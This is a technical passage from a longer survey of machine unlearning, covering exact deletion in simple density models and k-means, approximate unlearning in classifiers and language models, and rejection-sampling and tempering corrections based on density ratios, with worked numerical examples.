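A Gaussian distribution fitted by its mean and variance also allows exact deletion. In one dimension, one only needs to store the number of observations, their sum and the sum of their squares. For the values 2, 4 and 9, these are 3, 15 and 101, which give a mean of 5 and a variance of 101/3 − 5² ≈ 8.67. To delete the 9, one subtracts 1, 9 and 81. The remaining totals of 2, 6 and 20 give a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the same values one would get by fitting the Gaussian to 2 and 4 alone. A deletion takes the same amount of work regardless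 of the number of observations.

Deletion changes a fitted Gaussian less simply than a histogram, because a single Gaussian usually cannot represent the mixture in the formula above. Kong and Alfeld's intuition is that deletion lowers the likelihood around the deleted points and raises it far from them by at most a constant factor. This holds for histograms and kernel density estimates, but not always for a fitted Gaussian. Deleting the 9 cuts the density at 0, on the opposite side of the data, from 0.032 to 0.004. Deleting the 4 instead raises the variance to 12.25 and makes the density at 20 almost 70 times as large. Further out, the density ratio (the retrained density divided by the original) grows without limit, which is a problem for sampling methods that need an upper bound on it.

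Clustering is another exception, as Kong and Alfeld acknowledge. The k-means algorithm divides data into k groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest centre and then moving each centre to the average of its points. It produces a set of centres rather than a density, but its training data have no labels. Ginart and colleagues designed two versions of k-means with fast, exact deletion.

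The first version rounds the centres to a randomly shifted grid after each step. Suppose a centre is the average of 10,000 values between 0 and 1. Removing one value moves it by at most about 0.0001, so on a grid with a spacing of 0.01 the rounded centre changes at most about 1% of the time. The algorithm stores its intermediate results and uses them to check whether a deletion would have changed any rounded centre. If so, it retrains from scratch. Otherwise it keeps the centres and updates only the stored totals.

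The second version splits the data at random into subsets, clusters each subset, and then clusters the resulting centres. Deleting a point requires re-clustering only its subset and the centres, much as SISA retrains a single shard.

Ginart and colleagues ran 1,000 random deletions on six datasets and compared the total time with retraining ordinary k-means after every request. Three of the datasets show how much the gains vary:

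| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | Speed-up with rounded centres | Speed-up with subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2× | 25× |
| Celltype | 12,009 | 10 | 163× | 16× |
| Botnet | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584× | 71× |

Rounding does poorly on MNIST because each centre has 784 coordinates, and a change in any one of them forces a full retraining. Both versions also reduce clustering quality somewhat. Across the six datasets, rounding raised the k-means loss by 1% to 16%, and splitting raised it by 0.3% to 44%.

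### Easy and hard deletion in supervised models

Some supervised models allow cheap deletion for the same reason that histograms do. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, built a predictor from sums and counts. A small random part of the data, typically at most 1%, trains a base model that then stays fixed. The method sorts all inputs into bins of similar examples, and each bin stores the number of its examples and the sum of the base model's errors on them. To make a prediction, the predictor adds a correction based on the bin's average error to the base model's output. If four examples in a bin have errors that add up to 2.0, the average is 0.5. Deleting an example with an error of 1.1 leaves 0.9 across three examples, and the average becomes 0.3. (The full method uses several layers of bins.)

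If someone asks to delete an example that trained the base model, the provider must rebuild everything. When 0.5% of the data trains the base model, this happens for about one request in 200. The more accurate version came within two percentage points of SISA on 11 of 15 tasks, and on tasks with few classes its expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter. But this version deletes only an example's label, because all the inputs, including the deleted one, helped to define the bins. Tavory and colleagues don't redefine the bins after each deletion because they use ordinary k-means, and refitting it without a single point can change the bin of every example. A stricter version defines the bins using only the small fixed part of the data, so it deletes inputs as well as labels, but it is somewhat less accurate.

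Deep classifiers are supervised too, and deletion from them is hard. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting*, try to make it easier by borrowing from density models. They use Bayes' rule to estimate what a retrained classifier would predict for label y on input x:

p_new(y | x) ∝ [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] · [p_new(x | y) / p_old(x | y)] · p_old(y | x)

The first factor corrects for the change in each label's share of the data, and the second corrects for the change in how common similar inputs are among examples with that label. Suppose the training data contained 50 photographs of cats and 50 of dogs, and we remove ten of the dogs. The first factor is 1.11 for cats and 0.89 for dogs. If the original classifier assigned a photograph equal probabilities of "cat" and "dog", and photographs like it are now 20% less common among the dogs, the second factor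 is 0.8 for dogs and 1 for cats. The corrected probability of "dog" is then 39%.

To estimate the second factor, Shen and colleagues reduce each image to a few random combinations of its pixels and fit a Gaussian to each class. They delete examples from these Gaussians exactly, by subtraction, as with the 2, 4 and 9 above. They then update the deep classifier approximately, with one gradient step from its original weights that moves it toward the corrected predictions while limiting the damage to its accuracy on the retained images.

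The approximation is rough on harder datasets. Shen and colleagues deleted 400 random images in each of 20 rounds and averaged the results. On TinyImageNet, which they cut to 80,000 training images, the edited classifier nearly matched the retrained one on test images (42.2% accuracy compared with 42.5%) but was much less accurate on the retained images (49.6% compared with 75.6%). A rival method that could use the retained data did only slightly better on those images, at 53.9%.

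### Language models are a mixed case

A language model is a density model over texts, although strictly it assigns probabilities rather than densities because texts are discrete. It works one token, or word fragment, at a time. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. These probabilities let a tester query the model at a chosen prompt, as with a predictor.

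A deletion can leave a model's predictions for some prompts unchanged, because the next-word probabilities add up to one separately for each prompt. Suppose the training data are ten two-word texts: six copies of "red car", three of "red bus" and one of "blue car". A model that reproduces these frequencies starts with "blue" 10% of the time. Deleting one "red bus" raises this to 11.1%, an increase by a factor of 10/9. The probability of "bus" after "red" falls from 33% to 25%, but "car" is still certain to follow "blue". The probabilities of all three texts have changed, but a tester who uses only the prompt "blue" would not detect any change.

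Being able to query a language model with any prompt does not give access to its whole distribution, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Block and colleagues therefore call the total distance between two language models' distributions intractable to compute in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. They still treat unlearning as correcting a distribution rather than searching for the retrained weights. For language models, they estimate a density ratio for each possible next token and use it to reweight the original model's probabilities.

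The need to redistribute probability also causes trouble for methods that simply push a deleted answer down. A language model gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the three bins of the histogram are three possible tokens, one can lower the probability of C by gradient ascent, which means adjusting the scores to increase the loss on C. Two steps of size 1 have this effect:

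| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| After one step | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| After two steps | 0.804 | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| Retrained model | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

The probability of C soon falls close to its target of zero. But the probability of B falls when it should rise, and that of A rises far more than it should. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a "squeezing effect". When a model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, pushing down an unlikely one can lower the probability of every output except the most likely.

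Li and colleagues found a related problem in language models, where the most likely alternatives to a deleted answer are often paraphrases of it. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, to test a common method called negative preference optimization, which lowers the probability of the deleted answers. In one case, the probability score for the answer that an author writes her books in English fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's new answer was that she mainly writes in English.

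This reply alone is weak evidence, since a model never trained on the author might also answer "English". The comparison with a retrained model is better evidence. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the edited model's replies as considerably closer to the original answers than the retrained model's replies.

Where the probability goes depends on the model. In Llama 2, *ReLearn* (2025) found that suppressing the top token could promote the runner-up, which might be just as sensitive. In Gemma, which put nearly all its probability on one token, the probability spread over random tokens. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, also warn that suppressed probability may move to a synonym. They even out the scores of the leading candidates so that none becomes the new top token. This guards against paraphrases, but a retrained model need not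 give those candidates equal probability. Evening out the three bins would raise C from 0.1 to 0.333, when it should fall to zero.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the density

The histogram is a density model and Tavory and colleagues' binned predictor is a supervised one, but both can delete an example by subtraction because each example adds a separate term to a sum. Standard neural network training mixes the examples together in shared weights. Tavory and colleagues call this entanglement and regard it as the fundamental obstacle to deletion. Entanglement affects image classifiers as much as image generators.

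A large model can still be easy to delete from. A kernel density estimate built from a million colour photographs of 50,000 pixels each stores 150 billion numbers, but deleting a photograph only requires removing its kernel. Non-convexity, which allows the training loss to have many separate low points, does not rule out exact deletion either. Finding the best k-means clustering is a non-convex problem and computationally hard in general, but Ginart and colleagues achieved exact deletion by changing the training algorithm. Their rounding method works best when there are few parameters for the amount of data, and its weak result on MNIST suggests why it would not carry over easily to deep networks. Deep networks combine non-convexity with millions of shared weights, and Newton corrections break down for them whether they are predictors or generators.

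The effect of modeling a density is harder to measure in a large model. An image classifier and a GAN differ in their architecture, their training loss and the access they allow, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the target. A fairer test would use similar networks and the same deletions, and change only whether the model predicts labels or generates data.

Limited access is partly a problem for the provider too. Even with all the weights of a GAN, the provider cannot compute the density of a particular image and multiply it by a correction. The provider can instead draw images and discard some of them at random, which requires only an estimate of the density ratio.

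## Correcting the samples with a density ratio

Kong and Alfeld leave the original model as it is and change only how the provider draws samples from it. For each sample, the provider estimates how much more or less likely a retrained model would be to produce it, then keeps the sample or throws it away and draws again.

Write p(x) for the original model's density and p′(x) for the retrained model's. The method needs their ratio, r(x) = p′(x)/p(x), and a number B at least as large as the highest value of the ratio. To produce one sample, the provider follows three steps:

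1. Draw x from the original model.
2. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If r(x) is greater than B · u, return x. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Step 3 keeps x with probability r(x)/B. The density of drawing x and then keeping it is p(x) · r(x)/B, which equals p′(x)/B. Since 1/B is the same for every x, the kept samples follow the retrained distribution. This is rejection sampling, and with the exact ratio it keeps one draw in B on average.

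If we delete the single observation in the third bin of the earlier histogram, which had counts of 6, 3 and 1, the ratio is 10/9 in the first two bins and 0 in the third. With B = 10/9, the provider keeps every draw from the first two bins and none from the third, so it keeps 90% of all draws.

If the deleted observation is one of the three in the second bin, the counts become 6, 2 and 1. The provider now keeps two thirds of the draws from the second bin and all the draws from the other bins, which is again 90% of the total. The provider needs the random number because discarding every draw with a ratio below some threshold would either remove the second bin altogether or leave it unchanged.

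Azadi, Olsson and colleagues had already used this procedure in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) to make GAN images more realistic. Their target was the distribution of real images, and they took the ratio from the discriminator, the second of a GAN's two networks. For deletion, the target is the retrained model, which the provider doesn't have.

### Getting the ratio from a classifier

The provider has the full training set and the retain set, so Kong and Alfeld estimate the density ratio between the two sets and use it in place of the ratio between the two models.

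*A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) explains that fitting a density to each dataset and dividing tends to magnify the errors in the two fits, and that modelling the ratio directly avoids this. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) argues that estimating a ratio is much easier than estimating a density in most modern applications. Deletion has the further advantage that one of the two datasets contains the other.

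Suppose there are N training points and N′ of them have to go. Imagine two piles of cards. The first has a card for each of the N training points, and the second has a card for each of the N − N′ retained points. Shuffle the piles together and draw a card that shows x. By Bayes' rule,

r(x) = [N / (N − N′)] · P(second pile | x) / P(first pile | x)

where the first factor corrects for the different sizes of the piles. A deleted point has a card only in the first pile. A retained point has one in each, so its card is equally likely to come from either. Let f(x) be the probability that the card shows a deleted point. The probability of the second pile is then (1 − f)/2, and that of the first is f + (1 − f)/2, or (1 + f)/2. This gives

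r(x) = [N / (N − N′)] · (1 − f(x)) / (1 + f(x))

In practice, f is a classifier that distinguishes deleted points from retained ones. Its training data has to look like the shuffled cards, so each retained point must count twice. If the classifier takes a vote among nearby points, for example, each retained point gets two votes.

The double counting turns out to cancel. Suppose that x has three retained points and one deleted point nearby. With two votes for each retained point, f is 1/7, and (1 − f)/(1 + f) is 3/4. But 3/4 is simply the share of the four points that are retained. In general, if the retained points near x have total weight a and the deleted ones have total weight b, then f = b/(2a + b) and

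(1 − f) / (1 + f) = a / (a + b)

An ordinary classifier estimates the right-hand side when it counts every point once and returns the probability of "retained". If we call that probability g(x), the ratio is N/(N − N′) times g(x). Block and colleagues derive the same result from the mixture formula, showing that the retain distribution is proportional to the original distribution times the probability of "retained". Either method works if used consistently, but training f without the double weight and then using the formula with 1 + f removes too much. In the example, this gives 0.6 instead of 0.75.

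The ordinary classifier also simplifies the sampling. Since g(x) is at most 1, the ratio is at most N/(N − N′), and the provider can use that number as B. The probability of keeping a draw is then g(x). The provider just draws a sample, computes the probability that it belongs with the retained data, and keeps it with that probability.

For kernel density estimation, the classifier can recover the ratio exactly. The true ratio at x is N/(N − N′) times the sum of the retained points' bumps, divided by the sum of all the bumps. A classifier that weights each training point by the same bump returns this fraction.

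### A neural network for GANs

Kong and Alfeld doubt that simple classifiers can cope with complicated, high-dimensional data such as images. Even on two-dimensional data, their preliminary tests found logistic regression less effective than kernel and nearest-neighbour classifiers, perhaps because so few of the points are deleted ones. For GANs, they instead train a neural network T that assigns a number to each image. Training maximises

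(average of T(x) over the retain set) − (average of e^T(x) over the full training set)

A point x with density s(x) in the retained data and t(x) in the full data contributes s · T − t · e^T to the objective. The slope of this expression in T is s − t · e^T, which is zero when e^T = s/t. So after ideal training, e^T(x) is the density ratio.

In the histogram, the best value of e^T is 10/9 in the first two bins. The third bin adds nothing to the first average but still counts in the second, so training lowers T there without limit and the ratio goes to zero.

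(The published formula for the ratio is e^(T−1), which belongs to a slightly different loss. With the loss above, it would make every ratio too small by a factor of about 2.7. The kept samples would still follow the same distribution if B stayed the same, but the provider would discard more draws.)

The objective comes from a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The general technique is called variational divergence minimisation. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead gives the loss of a standard GAN discriminator, with T/(1 − T) as the ratio. Azadi and colleagues obtain their ratio in the same way. Kong and Alfeld report that the Kullback–Leibler version works well in practice.

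Unlike the classifier formula, this network's design does not keep e^T below N/(N − N′), so the provider has to choose B some other way.

### What the consistency theorems guarantee

The correction multiplies the original model by a ratio estimated from data. The result can be close to the retrained model only if the original and retrained models are both close to the distributions behind their data. Kong and Alfeld assume that the training set and the retain set are random samples from two different distributions, and that the deletion is small. Under these assumptions, they prove two theorems for consistent learners, which approach the true distribution as the amount of data grows.

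The first theorem needs a strong form of consistency. With high probability, the learned density must be within a factor c_N of the true density at every point, including regions with hardly any data, and c_N must shrink to 1 as N grows. Some ratio estimator then exists for which the total absolute difference between the corrected and the retrained density is at most

4 · (c_N + c_{N−N′} − 2)

If both learned densities are within 1% of the true density everywhere, this comes to 0.08, on a scale where two distributions that don't overlap are 2 apart.

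For a small deletion, the original model may already be closer to the retrained model than the theorem guarantees. With kernel density estimation, the two models differ by at most 2N′/N on the same scale. For 10 deletions from 10,000 points, this is 0.002, so the original model, left unchanged, would be at least forty times closer to the retrained model than the theorem guarantees. The theorem's bound becomes useful only when the learner's error is much smaller than the share of data deleted.

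The second theorem uses a more realistic assumption, namely that the total absolute difference between the learned and the true density is at most ε_N. Its conclusion is also weaker. It covers the gap between the corrected and the retrained density averaged over draws from the original model, and bounds this average by

2 · (ε_{N−N′} + M · ε_N)

where M is the largest value of the ratio between the two data distributions. The proof has a flaw, however. It treats a bound on the total difference as if it held at each point. This is fine for discrete outcomes, where the difference at one outcome cannot exceed the total. But two densities can differ enormously over a very short interval and still have a small total difference. For densities, the bound needs an extra factor for the height of the original model's highest peak, which is about 40 for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01.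 (A similar factor, for the forget distribution's peak, appears in Block and colleagues' bound for concentrated forget sets.)

Both theorems establish only that a suitable estimator exists. The proofs construct one by fitting a density model to the full data, fitting another to the retain set, and taking the ratio of the two. If the provider used the original learner for both fits, the correction would be perfect, but fitting it to the retain set would already be retraining the model. A density model that takes less compute to fit avoids this. Kong and Alfeld instead use a classifier or a neural network, and experiments are needed to show how well those work.

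### How many draws go to waste

A larger B requires more draws, so setting it too high wastes draws without distorting the result. If B is too small, the samples with the highest ratios end up too rare, because no draw can be kept with probability above 1.

For a kernel density estimate, the density ratio is at most N/(N − N′) because the full data are a mixture that contains the retained data. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) deliberately uses the same property by comparing a distribution with an equal mixture of itself and another distribution. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 2, so the convergence proofs don't need a separate assumption that it is bounded.

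For other learners, Kong and Alfeld show that if deleting any one point can raise the density anywhere by a factor of at most e^ε, then deleting N′ points can raise it by a factor of at most e^(N′ε). This bound grows exponentially with N′. The table compares the two bounds for N = 400 and ε = 0.1.

| Points deleted | Kernel bound | Draws kept | Stability bound | Draws kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
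| 4 | 1.01 | 99% | 1.49 | 67% |
| 40 | 1.11 | 90% | 54.6 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1.33 | 75% | 22,026 | 0.005% |

After 40 deletions, a provider who relies on the stability bound with ε = 0.1 keeps one draw in 55, although with a kernel estimate they could keep nine in ten. The gap comes mostly from the value of ε. In a kernel estimate with 400 points, the first deletion raises the density by a factor of at most 400/399, which corresponds to an ε of 0.0025. The bounds for all 40 deletions multiply to exactly 400/360. So the stability bound is reasonable when someone can prove a very small ε, but close to useless when the best provable value is 0.1.

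This condition restricts only increases. Deletion may lower the density near the deleted points by any amount, which is what one wants from it.

For some learners, such as a single fitted Gaussian, the ratio can grow without limit in the tails, so no finite B exists. But samples from the tails are rare, and another of Kong and Alfeld's results makes use of this for single deletions. If the squared logarithm of the ratio averages less than ε over draws from the original model, then for a share 1 − δ of these draws

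log r(x) ≤ √(ε · (1 − δ) / δ)

When ε and δ are both 0.01, the ratio is at most about 2.7 for 99% of samples. For the remaining 1% it could be higher, and the correction would make those samples too rare.

Azadi and colleagues had no theoretical bound on the density ratio for images, so they used the largest ratio among 10,000 generated images as the bound and raised it whenever they found a larger one. With this bound, 98.9% of generated images had less than a one in 10,000 chance of being kept. They then shifted the acceptance probabilities upward to keep more images. The kept images no longer followed the target distribution exactly, but they still improved by the usual measures. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) also notes that the bound can be very large for high-dimensional data, which makes acceptance very rare.

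Deletion should be an easier case, because the original and retrained models usually resemble each other far more than a GAN's output resembles real photographs. This similarity helps only if the estimated ratio is accurate enough to reflect it.

### Experiments on points in the plane

Kong and Alfeld first tested the method on a problem where they could compute the right answer. They drew 400 points from a mixture of eight Gaussians in a circle and deleted a random share of the points from every other cluster. For example, deleting a fifth of the points in those four clusters removes about 40 points. The model was a kernel density estimate with a bandwidth, or bump width, of 0.1. They repeated the experiment with points spread over eight squares of a checkerboard.

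To compare the corrected model with the retrained one, they drew 400 samples from each, averaged the logarithm of the true density ratio over each set, and repeated this 250 times. The two collections of averages largely overlapped for a wide range of classifiers. Kernel classifiers generally did better than nearest-neighbour ones, which worked best with 10 to 50 neighbours. The match was worse when more points had to be removed, and slightly worse on the checkerboard.

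The best results came from kernel classifiers with a bandwidth close to the model's own. This is expected, because the estimated ratio is algebraically exact when the bandwidths are equal. The correction also worked when the bandwidths differed or the classifier was of another type, which is more informative. A kernel density estimate doesn't need this correction, because it allows exact deletion.

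### Experiments on GANs

The GAN experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing, respectively. Each dataset has ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. Kong and Alfeld deleted a random 10% to 40% of either the even-labelled or the odd-labelled images. They trained the ratio network for 40 epochs, or passes through the data, while retraining the GAN took 200. They set B to 10.

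A separate classifier labeled 50,000 images drawn from each model. The corrected model produced fewer images with the affected labels, and its label frequencies were close to the retrained model's. Results varied more between runs when the deleted images had odd labels.

The correction was 10.9 times faster than retraining on MNIST and 12.0 times faster on Fashion-MNIST, partly because it trains for a fifth of the epochs and partly because it doesn't train a generator. But sampling then involves discarding draws for as long as the model is in use. If the estimated ratio averages 1, B = 10 requires an average of ten draws for every image kept, or half a million for the 50,000 images in the test. Each draw requires running both the generator and the ratio network.

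A value of 10 is also much higher than the data alone require. Deleting 40% of the even digits removes about a fifth of MNIST, so the ratio between the data distributions is at most about 1.25. The extra margin presumably allows for errors in the network's estimates.

Kong and Alfeld checked image quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover all the classes. The table gives the scores for the largest deletions, averaged over runs.

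| Dataset | Deleted | Original | Retrained | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40% of even labels | 7.66 | 7.29 ± 0.04 | 7.52 ± 0.13 |
| MNIST | 40% of odd labels | 7.66 | 7.60 ± 0.06 | 7.11 ± 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% of even labels | 6.62 | 6.45 ± 0.04 | 6.69 ± 0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% of odd labels | 6.62 | 6.14 ± 0.15 | 6.29 ± 0.08 |

Quality mostly held up, except in the second row, where the score was half a point lower and varied a lot. In both rows with even labels, the corrected model's score was closer to the original's than to the retrained model's. This is weak evidence, but it fits what we'd expect from a method that can only filter the original model's images.

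### What label frequencies cannot show

Because the deletion was random within each label, the deleted 4s look much like the retained 4s, and the data distribution changes only in how common each label is. Suppose half the images show even digits and the provider deletes 30% of those. The even share falls from 50% to about 41%. The ratio of the new data distribution to the old one is then 1.18 for every image of an odd digit and 0.82 for every image of an even one.

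A much cruder method would pass the same test. The provider could run a digit classifier on each draw, keep all the odd digits, and keep even ones with probability 0.7. The label frequencies would be right, although this filter uses no information about which 4s were deleted.

The frequencies are therefore good evidence that the ratio network learned the change in the labels, but not evidence about any particular image. If the original GAN reproduced one person's handwritten 4, the crude filter would let 70% of the copies through, and their share of the kept images would fall by only 18%. A retrained GAN might never produce such a copy. A larger sample would not help, because a more precise count of the 4s still contains no information about who wrote them.

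### Errors that the correction leaves in place

An estimated ratio is usually a little off, so multiplying the original density by it gives a result that doesn't add up to one. If the estimates for the three bins of the histogram are 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1, the products are 0.72, 0.33 and 0.01, which add up to 1.06. Rejection sampling normalizes the products without computing their total, so a kept sample falls in the three bins with probabilities 0.679, 0.311 and 0.009.

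But computing the corrected density itself requires the total, which for a continuous model is an integral. Averaging the ratio over many draws from the original model gives an estimate. The total is easier to compute for language models, where it is a sum over a finite list of possible next tokens. The bound in the first consistency theorem applies to the density before it is divided by the total, and the division can as much as double the error.

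A more basic problem is that the estimator targets the ratio between the data distributions, while the provider needs the ratio between the two trained models. Suppose that the histogram's learner adds one imaginary observation to each bin, a common way to avoid probabilities of zero. After the deletion in the third bin, the probabilities are:

| | First bin | Second bin | Third bin |
|---|---|---|---|
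| Original model | 0.538 | 0.308 | 0.154 |
| Retrained model | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Original model, corrected with the data ratio | 0.636 | 0.364 | 0 |

The data ratio is zero in the third bin, so the corrected model never produces a sample there, but the retrained model would do so one time in twelve. The corrected model is wrong even though the estimate of the data ratio is exact. Kong and Alfeld acknowledge this bias and argue that it shrinks when the learner is consistent and flexible enough to match its data closely. Here the bias shrinks as the counts grow, because one imaginary observation has less effect.

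A filter also cannot add images that the original GAN never draws, such as a 7 with a crossbar, even if the retrained GAN would draw them. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) raises this objection to rejection sampling in general, and also objects that it wastes draws. It proposes using the slope of the estimated ratio to modify each sample instead of discarding it.

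### Large datasets and access to the weights

In both versions of their paper, Kong and Alfeld warn that the method may be hard to apply to large, modern datasets, because the ratio becomes difficult to estimate as the data grow more complex. This need not contradict the view that ratios are easier to estimate than densities, since a ratio that is easy to estimate on average can still be hard to estimate where it matters.

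If a provider deletes one photograph out of a million, the data ratio is about 1.000001 almost everywhere and lower only very close to that photograph. A classifier that gives every image a probability of 1 of being "retained" correctly labels 99.9999% of the training data, but it rejects no samples, so the corrected model is the same as the original.

The other limitation is that the provider must keep the original weights, because every sample requires them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can skip the filter and sample from the original model, which was trained on the deleted data. The method can offer at most what Xu and colleagues call weak unlearning, since it corrects the outputs without changing the weights. It therefore suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers and returns only filtered samples, but not one that lets people download the model.

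The filter also needs protection, because the provider trains it to distinguish the deleted data from the rest. Someone who obtained an accurate filter could search for images that it almost always rejects, and these would resemble the images that people had asked the provider to delete. Kong and Alfeld also use the ratio in a statistical test for whether a deletion took place.

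## Why memorised points survive a good correction

Block and colleagues (ICML 2026) calculated how much deleted material a good classifier can leave in the corrected model. The risk is greatest when the deleted data form a sharp peak in the density. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) links such peaks to memorised examples, which a model reproduces far more often than it would if it had not been trained on them.

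### Retain Error and Forget Error

The analysis starts from the earlier mixture of a retain density p_R and a forget density p_F, where γ is the forget share. The corrected model p̂ is the original density p times the classifier's probability of "retained", renormalised. Block and colleagues measure its distance from p_R in two ways:

Retain Error = average of ln(p_R(x) / p̂(x)) over draws from p_R

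Forget Error = average of |p_R(x) − p̂(x)| over draws from p_F

Retain Error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends little on regions with no retained data. If a corrected model is perfect except that 1% of its samples are copies of a deleted photograph, everything else is 1% too rare, and the Retain Error is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. Forget Error compares the two densities where the deleted data lie, so it detects the copies directly.

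The quality of the classifier enters through its excess risk δ. This is its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label) minus the lowest average loss that any classifier could achieve. The first bound is

Retain Error ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The proof also uses the classifier to estimate the forget density, from p times the probability of "deleted". The excess risk is at least (1 − γ) times the Retain Error plus γ times the corresponding divergence for the forget estimate. Neither term can be negative, so a small excess risk keeps the Retain Error small.

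The second bound contains the highest value of the forget density, its peak:

Forget Error ≤ peak · √(2δ / (1 − γ))

A standard inequality limits the total absolute difference between p_R and p̂ to the square root of twice the Retain Error. Averaging over the forget density can then multiply that difference by as much as the density's peak value.

### A good classifier and a narrow peak

With a forget share of 0.01, an excess risk of 0.001 and a peak density of 1,000, Retain Error is at most about 0.001, but the bound on Forget Error is about 45. An upper bound can be far above the true error, so Block and colleagues also constructed a case in which Forget Error does grow with the peak density.

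Suppose the deleted data are spread evenly over an interval of length 0.001 that contains no retained data. A perfect classifier would give every point there probability zero of being "retained". The classifier in the construction gives 0.095 instead and makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its loss on a deleted point is −ln(1 − 0.095), or about 0.1, and one point in a hundred is deleted, so its excess risk is about 0.001.

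The original model puts 1% of its probability on the interval. The correction multiplies this by 0.095 and renormalises, which leaves 0.096%. Spread over a length of 0.001, that is a density of 0.96, where the density of the retained data is zero. The Forget Error is therefore 0.96. In general, this construction gives

peak · γ · (1 − e^(−δ/γ)) / (1 − γ · e^(−δ/γ))

The correction reduced the Forget Error from 10 to 0.96 and the share of forget-set material in the output from 1% to about 0.1%, removing about nine tenths of each. A Forget Error of 0.96 therefore does not mean that the correction failed 96% of the time.

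Forget Error also depends on the units. If we measure positions in units a thousand times smaller, the interval has length 1, the peak is 1 and the Forget Error is 0.00096, although the model still draws the same samples. Retain Error doesn't change, because it uses a ratio of two densities. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) raises the same problem for methods that use density to detect outliers, because changing the coordinates can change the scores.

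The remaining 0.1% can still matter. A model retrained without the data would never produce a sample in that interval, but 1,000 samples from the corrected model have a 62% chance of including at least one. If the interval holds slight variations of one patient's X-ray, any such sample is close to a copy. If the deleted data were spread over many different images, the same 0.1% would reveal much less about each one. The peak does reflect this difference, though on an arbitrary scale.

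### Flattening the density before correcting it

Block and colleagues' method, Temper-Then-Tilt, first raises the original density to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is at least 1. It then multiplies by the classifier's probability of "retained", g(x), and renormalises:

p̂(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/T) · g(x)

At T = 2, tempering takes the square root of the density, so a peak 100 times as high as its surroundings becomes 10 times as high, and the classifier has less to remove. Among all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original, a tempered version has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out.

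Suppose the retained data in the example above are spread evenly over a stretch of length 1. The original density is then 10 on the deleted interval and 0.99 elsewhere. The table also includes a rival method that squares the classifier's output and leaves the original density unchanged.

| | Share of output from the deleted interval | Retain Error | Forget Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 0.01 | 10 |
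| Classifier only | 0.096% | 0.00096 | 0.96 |
| Tempering at T = 2, then classifier | 0.030% | 0.0003 | 0.30 |
| Squared classifier, no tempering | 0.009% | 0.00009 | 0.09 |

The general bound for the tempered model has two parts. One is a bias from the flattening. The other grows in proportion to

peak^(1/T) · δ^(1/(2k))

where k is at least T and depends on how heavy the tails of the density are. With a peak of 1,000 and T = 2, the first factor falls from 1,000 to about 32. The second factor gets worse. For δ = 0.001 and k = 2, it rises from 0.03 to 0.18. The product still falls from about 32 to 5.6, leaving out constants, but with a low peak or a better classifier the exchange could be a bad one.

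Tempering also introduces an error that no classifier can remove. In the three-bin histogram with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, tempering with T = 2 gives 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193. A perfect classifier then empties the third bin, which leaves 0.586 and 0.414, while retraining gives 0.667 and 0.333. The corrected model therefore gives too little probability to common outputs and too much to rare ones. The bound on this extra Retain Error grows as the entropy of the retained data falls, so concentrated data are affected most.

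The third bin also shows that tempering lowers only peaks that stand above the rest. If the forget share in the earlier example were 0.01% instead of 1%, the density on the interval would be 0.1, and T = 2 would raise it to about 0.32. Before the classifier was applied, the deleted material would be about three times as common as in the original model.

Block and colleagues tested these predictions on one-dimensional data. A tenth of the points, the ones to be forgotten, came from a Gaussian centred at 0, and the rest came from a Gaussian with mean and variance 1. When the forget variance was one millionth, which gives a peak density of about 400, Forget Error fell steadily up to T = 3, the highest temperature they tried. At a variance of one thousandth, it fell and then rose again. At a variance of 1, it was lowest with no tempering (T = 1). This last result is less reliable because a shortcut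 in the calculation assumes that the tempered Gaussians hardly overlap. More data also reduced the need for tempering. With 400 training points and a variance of one thousandth, T = 1 was again best. Retain Error rose with temperature in every setting.

### Is tempering necessary?

Block and colleagues describe their theory as a proof that tempering is necessary for concentrated forget sets. This claim seems too strong. The lower bound shows that a small excess risk alone is not enough, and in the example that proves it, squaring the classifier's output works better than tempering at T = 2. Block and colleagues reply to this kind of alternative that a sharpened classifier still has some excess risk, so the bounds, including the peak, still apply. This is correct, but the sharpened classifier in the example has less than a tenth of the excess risk of the one it replaces.

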